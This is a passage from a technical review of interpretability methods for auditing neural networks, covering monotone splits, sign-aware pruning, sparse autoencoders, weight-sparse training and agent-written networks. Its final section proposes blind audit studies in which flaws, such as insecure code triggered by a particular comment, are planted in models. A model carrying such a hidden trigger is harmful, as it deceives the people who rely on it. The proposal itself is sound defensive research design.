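Subtracting v from u gives W(p − q), the sum that the original units receive, and max(u, v) − v equals max(u − v, 0), the original ReLU. No step uses a negative weight, so both parts are monotone, and they are also convex. In the worked example, p and q carry the 15 and 8 that reach h₂.

The split covers every unit of a ReLU network, leaves its outputs unchanged and takes a fraction of a second. But it doesn't give an auditor the guarantees of a monotone network, because f is the difference between two monotone functions. The upper bound on f is the highest value of g minus the lowest value of h, and these occur at opposite corners of the input range. With x₁ from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 4, g runs from 10 to 106 and h from 35 to 105, so f must lie between −95 and 71. Bounding each unit separately gave a tighter range, −95 to 50.

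The numbers also grow quickly, because p and q never cancel. Ten layers with weights (2, −1) and (1, 2) enlarge a signal at most 3,125-fold in the original network, but the sum of p and q can grow 59,049-fold. In the late layers of the image classifier VGG16, activations reached about 10¹⁸, and rounding errors overwhelmed the result. Zimmermann and Loho therefore multiply a whole layer by 0.1 whenever one of its activations exceeds 10, then adjust p and q so that their difference matches the original activation. After this correction, p and q are no longer the exact values that the two monotone parts would compute.

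Gradients explode in the same way. To counter this, Zimmermann and Loho subtract α times the product of the absolute values of all later weight matrices at each layer. With α = 0, the result is the gradient of the parts, and with α = 0.5 it is a multiple of the original network's gradient. They use values in between, mostly 0.3 and 0.4, so the numbers in their attribution maps are not exact gradients of g, h or f. An auditor therefore can't read a value of 3 in these maps as the effect of a small change in an activation.

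### Maps that point at the object

Zimmermann and Loho use these corrected gradients to show which parts of a photograph matter to a classifier. An existing method, LayerCAM, multiplies each activation in a layer by its gradient and adds up the results at each position. SplitCAM does the same with the split network. The researchers chose layers and settings on 50 images and tested them on 566 others, using the classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18.

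One test checks how often the most important pixel in the map lies on the object. Another replaces the most important pixels, up to 20% of the image, with the image's average colour and measures how far the score for the class drops. A larger drop means the map marks pixels the classifier depends on.

| Map | On the object, VGG16 (%) | Drop in score, VGG16 | On the object, ResNet18 (%) | Drop in score, ResNet18 |
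|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, best layer for locating objects | 93.8 | 1.59 | 97.2 | 0.88 |
| SplitCAM, best layer for score drops | 83.6 | 2.40 | 74.7 | 1.40 |
| LayerCAM, best layer for locating objects | 85.5 | 2.19 | 97.1 | 0.89 |
| LayerCAM, best layer for score drops | 79.8 | 2.47 | 86.5 | 1.43 |
| Random map | 45.8 | 1.59 | 44.0 | 1.07 |

SplitCAM is clearly better than LayerCAM at locating objects in VGG16 and about equal in ResNet18. But the SplitCAM map that points at the object most often is no better than a random map at finding the pixels VGG16 depends on, and it is worse on ResNet18. The test may favor the random map because it scatters the damage over the whole image. Even so, pointing at the object is weak evidence that a map is faithful, and an auditor may be looking for cases where a classifier relies on the background.

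The choice of α matters a great deal. SplitGrad is a simpler method that uses only the corrected gradients. The pixel it ranked most important was on the object in 40.1% of images with α = 0, 95.6% with α = 0.35 and 89.8% with α = 0.5. The exact gradients of the parts (α = 0) did worse than chance, and the best maps came from a blend (α = 0.35) that has no exact meaning.

A third method, SplitLRP, passes the class score backwards through the split network, dividing it among units in proportion to their contributions. The researchers reset the last three layers of VGG16 to random values, which should change any map that explains the classifier's decision. SplitLRP ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order as before. Rank collapse would produce this result, because SplitLRP passes the score back through nonnegative matrices. SplitCAM's rankings changed much more, with correlations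 of 0.10 to 0.73 between the old and new maps.

Zimmermann and Loho also trained networks on handwritten digits, building each from the start as the difference of two monotone networks, g and h. They gave g the image and h its negative, 1 − x. The gradients of g followed the strokes present in the image, while those of h picked out missing strokes, such as the ones that would turn a 3 into an 8. This is close to the "for" and "against" reading that motivates sign constraints. However, they could not show that the two parts of the split VGG16 and ResNet18 differ in the same way. They have also worked out how to split networks that multiply activations, as transformers do, but have not yet tested the attribution methods on such a network.

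### Pruning positive and negative connections separately

An auditor can also use signs after training to look for the connections that a particular decision needs. Pruning methods usually score every connection and delete the lowest-scoring ones. If most of the deleted connections are negative, the remaining negative connections no longer balance the positive ones, and units may respond to things they used to ignore.

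*Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) prunes positive and negative connections separately to preserve the balance between them, and uses a new rule for how much to prune in each layer. Applied to the image classifier AlexNet, the method produced 1,000 circuits, one for each class. The circuits needed 6% of the network and were sparser and more accurate than those from earlier methods. The improvement comes from both changes together, so it doesn't show how much separating the signs contributes.

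The circuits shared most of their early connections and few of their later ones. They kept about 93% of the connections in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, where the median connection belonged to three of the 1,000 circuits. An auditor who wanted to know why AlexNet recognises one class could therefore ignore most of the connections in the later layers.

The circuits were also 2% more accurate than the full network, so they must sometimes disagree with the model they are supposed to explain. That is a drawback in an audit, because a flaw that causes the model's mistakes might be among the 94% of connections that the pruning removed.

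### Factorizing a model's activity

An auditor can look for concepts in the activations instead of splitting the weights. Suppose X is a table of activations with a row for each unit and a column for each input. If no activation is negative, nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) can approximate X as the product WH. Each column of W is a possible concept, and H holds the strength of each concept in each input.

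Semi-NMF also handles negative activations. It keeps H nonnegative, so a concept can still be present or absent but never negative. But it lets W contain numbers of either sign, so concepts can now cancel. If one concept has the pattern (1, −1) and another has (−1, 1), an input that contains both equally produces no activity.

Semi-NMF also loses the uniqueness that NMF sometimes has. With two or more concepts, we can always mix a little of each coefficient into the others and undo the mixing in W. For example, add a tenth of the second coefficient to the first and a tenth of the first to the second. The coefficients stay nonnegative, and the new patterns

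(w₁ − 0.1w₂)/0.99 and (w₂ − 0.1w₁)/0.99

reproduce the same activity, where w₁ and w₂ are the old patterns. In NMF, the minus signs could make a pattern negative and so rule out the change. Semi-NMF allows it, so an auditor needs a further reason to prefer one set of concepts. Minimum volume is one such reason. Sparsity is another, since the mixing turns a coefficient of zero into a positive one whenever the other concept is present.

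A sparse autoencoder is close to semi-NMF with a sparsity rule, because its feature activations are nonnegative and its output weights can have either sign. The main difference is that the autoencoder computes the activations with a small network instead of searching for the best ones for each input, so an auditor can apply it quickly to new text.

### Concepts with two directions

Zhu and colleagues object that a nonnegative autoencoder needs an on/off pair of features for a concept with two directions, such as sentiment, which runs from praise to criticism. They trace this to the sparsity rules behind the usual activation functions, including ReLU and TopK, which penalize or limit the number or size of active features and also forbid negative values. AbsTopK removes only the ban on negative values.

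The researchers compared AbsTopK and TopK codes on six tasks, using two layers in each of four language models. AbsTopK scored higher in 41 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in six. It scored higher in all 16 comparisons on the tests most relevant to an auditor who wants to remove a concept cleanly. In one of these tests, a classifier has learned to use gender as a clue to someone's profession, and the researchers delete features to break the link. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK scored 0.35 on this test and TopK scored 0.26.

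But deleting a signed feature removes both its positive and negative ends, so a fairer test would let the nonnegative autoencoder delete twice as many features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* found that AbsTopK did worse than TopK on real models, but that signed codes reduced reconstruction error by 30–40% on synthetic data. The advantage of signed codes may therefore depend on how many of a model's concepts have opposites. Unlike sentiment, "Golden Gate Bridge" has no opposite, so the negative end of its feature would be empty or stand for something unrelated.

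Nonnegative codes also make monitoring simpler, because zero means that a concept is absent and a single threshold can trigger an alarm. With a signed feature, the auditor has to interpret and monitor both its positive and negative values. But a signed feature is more convenient for steering a model along a line.

Zhu and colleagues allowed 256 active features at a time in Qwen3-4B, so fully describing the model's activity at one token in one layer would involve 256 features. They skipped the automated readability test because other researchers have questioned its reliability, so their results don't show how many of those features a person could understand.

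Even a perfect list of features would leave the connections between them unexplained. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication of interpretability research, describes interference weights, which arise because many features share a smaller number of dimensions. Suppose one feature writes (1, 0) into the residual stream, and a later unit detects another feature by taking the dot product of the stream with (0.6, 0.8). The connection from the first feature to that unit has a weight of 0.6, even though the two may be unrelated. If the unit has a bias of −0.7, the first feature alone never activates it, but an auditor who reads only the weights would see a strong excitatory connection.

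Auditors may not need a second network to find sparse circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in ordinary feedforward layers describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Using neurons also avoids the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But sparse descriptions aren't necessarily readable, and in *DUNE*'s comparison the neurons scored lower than the features on having a single meaning.

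### Forcing most weights to zero

Weight sparsity is the most direct alternative to a sign constraint. Both must be built in during training, but sparsity limits the number of connections rather than their signs. Gao and colleagues trained sparse language models by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually tightened the limit, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

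To measure circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code. In one, the model has to use the line that created a variable to determine whether it is a set or a string. They compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well, and pruned each one to the smallest circuit that reached a target loss on the task. The standard target was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size held when they varied the target.

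Comparing models at the same loss matters, since a worse model might have smaller circuits simply because it does less. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost" but values weight sparsity because it guarantees no interference weights.

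When the researchers widened a sparse model without increasing its number of nonzero weights, both its predictions and its circuits improved. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce interpretable frontier models.

The researchers also examined only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The main parts of the string-closing circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them, so someone might find it without knowing the task. The six channels in the list-closing circuit have 283 connections, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such examples.

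Researchers also disagree about whether the circuits are faithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but argues that the pruned circuits do not match the model's "true computations". Such a mismatch is possible because pruning favors circuits that solve the task with few units, whether or not they solve it the way the full model does. If a model combines two strategies, pruning may keep the simpler one and discard the one the model usually relies on. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which shows that the circuit's units matter but not that they work alone. They acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect.

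### Connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one

Training a new model doesn't by itself help an auditor who has to examine an existing one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model, with translators at every layer that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training optimizes for good predictions when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

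They then changed the sparse model's channel for quotation marks so that it represented a single quote instead of a double one, and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These are only two examples, but they test the explanation on the dense model, which is the one the auditor cares about.

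Gao and colleagues got readable circuits without any sign constraint. The sparse models' weights can be positive or negative, and the translators use AbsTopK, so they keep negative activations.

Other researchers have tried to get sparse structure with less computation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factorizes the weight matrices of a trained model into sparse ones. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a trained model until each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. The fine-tuning makes it easier to trace how information moves between positions, but it leaves the feedforward layers as dense as before.

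They also describe an activation function meant to make neurons compete. It multiplies each value by its softmax weight, so values of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05. More neurons then had a single meaning, but the suppressed neurons carried a mixture of features in their small activations, which later normalization layers could amplify. An auditor who ignored those activations would miss some of the features the model was using.

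### Testing weights one at a time

An auditor with no particular task in mind could try to explain every weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* automates this by deleting a weight, recording where the model's predictions change most, and asking a language model to describe those places. The description is a short program, such as one that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

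The researchers then restore the weight only where the description holds, and separately only where it doesn't. Suppose deleting the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it in the described places leaves an increase of 0.002, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, those other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so this weight scores 80%. A weight passes if it scores at least 75% and its description applies to no more than half the text.

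The test has to include new text. On the text used to write the descriptions, 37.3% of the sampled nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model, compared with 12.0% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Requiring reliable scores on ten new samples cut these figures to 15% and 0.4%. These two models learned from different kinds of text, so the better comparison is between the other sparse and dense models (9.6% and 1.5%), which have the same design and were trained on the same stories.

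The weights that pass can have quite specific descriptions. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the sparse models' predictions passed.

That still leaves most of the important weights unexplained. A flaw can only be in the nonzero weights, so counting the 99% that are zero would overstate how much of the model the auditor understands. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does, and the short programs can only refer to nearby words. A weight that matters whenever the text discusses a medical emergency would probably fail the test, even if a person could describe it easily.

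### Weights written by an AI agent

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) build networks without training them. They have an AI agent write a network's weights in code, test the network and revise it, without any automatic fitting. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, the best agent's networks got every test example right, and half of them needed no more than about 166 parameters. The networks often carry out a textbook algorithm, so an explanation of how they work is available before they are built.

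The researchers also tested whether a short description captures the whole network. An AI system described the network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from that text and the task. All the rebuilt networks for algorithmic tasks were perfectly accurate. Accuracy alone would prove little, since an agent might solve the task without reading the description, but the rebuilt networks were also close to the originals in size. They had 1.74 times as many parameters on average, compared with 2,043 times for networks that an agent built without a description.

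Language tasks were harder. The networks did much better than always guessing the most common answer on three of the four, but failed at the fourth, recognising paraphrases. The best network for classifying sentiment uses 1,515 word patterns and a crude rule for negation. An auditor can read such a model, but it can't replace one that writes code or holds a conversation.

The description test requires an account of the whole model, unlike circuit tests, which cover one task at a time. Researchers could also use it in the proposed comparison between trained and converted Dale networks, to see which kind can be described more briefly or more accurately.

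### Which methods would find a planted flaw?

The methods fail an auditor in different ways:

| Method | Coverage | Main doubt about faithfulness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone split | Every unit of a ReLU network | Corrected gradients have no exact meaning | Very little |
| Sign-aware pruning | One circuit per class | Circuits outperform the network | A separate search for each circuit |
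| Sparse autoencoder | The activity it can reconstruct | Misses some activity and doesn't explain connections | Training a second network |
| Weight-sparse training | A few circuits, and up to 15% of nonzero weights | Circuits may solve a task differently from the full model | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Weights written by an agent | The whole network | Little, since the code sets the weights | Works only on simple tasks so far |

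None of these studies tested whether auditors could find a flaw deliberately hidden in a model. Nobody seems to have run such a test on models with different constraints either, so there is no direct evidence that any constraint, including a sign constraint, makes an audit more successful.

Gao and colleagues come closest. They found a real flaw by reading the circuit that closes lists. Because the circuit averages a signal for open brackets, they predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list as if it were nested, and it did. But they already knew which behaviour to examine, and a few tests with unusual comments might have revealed the same problem.

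A proper comparison would start with pairs of models that perform equally well, one constrained and one ordinary. Researchers would plant the same flaw, such as writing insecure code after a particular comment, in some models of each kind and leave the others clean. Auditors would not know which models were flawed. Some auditors would see only the models' outputs, to show how much access to the internals helps.

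The clean models are necessary because an auditor could otherwise get a perfect score by flagging every model. Suppose auditors catch 80% of flawed models but also flag 40% of clean ones. If one model in 100 is flawed, only about 2% of flagged models will be flawed. The researchers would need to report false alarms as well as successes, and the hours and computation each audit took.

They should also repeat the comparison with models that cost the same to train. A weight-sparse model might be much easier to audit than a dense model of equal ability, but a developer with a fixed budget would have to accept a far weaker model. A Dale network would give up less ability if it trained as well at scale as it does in small experiments, so even a modest improvement in auditing might justify using one.
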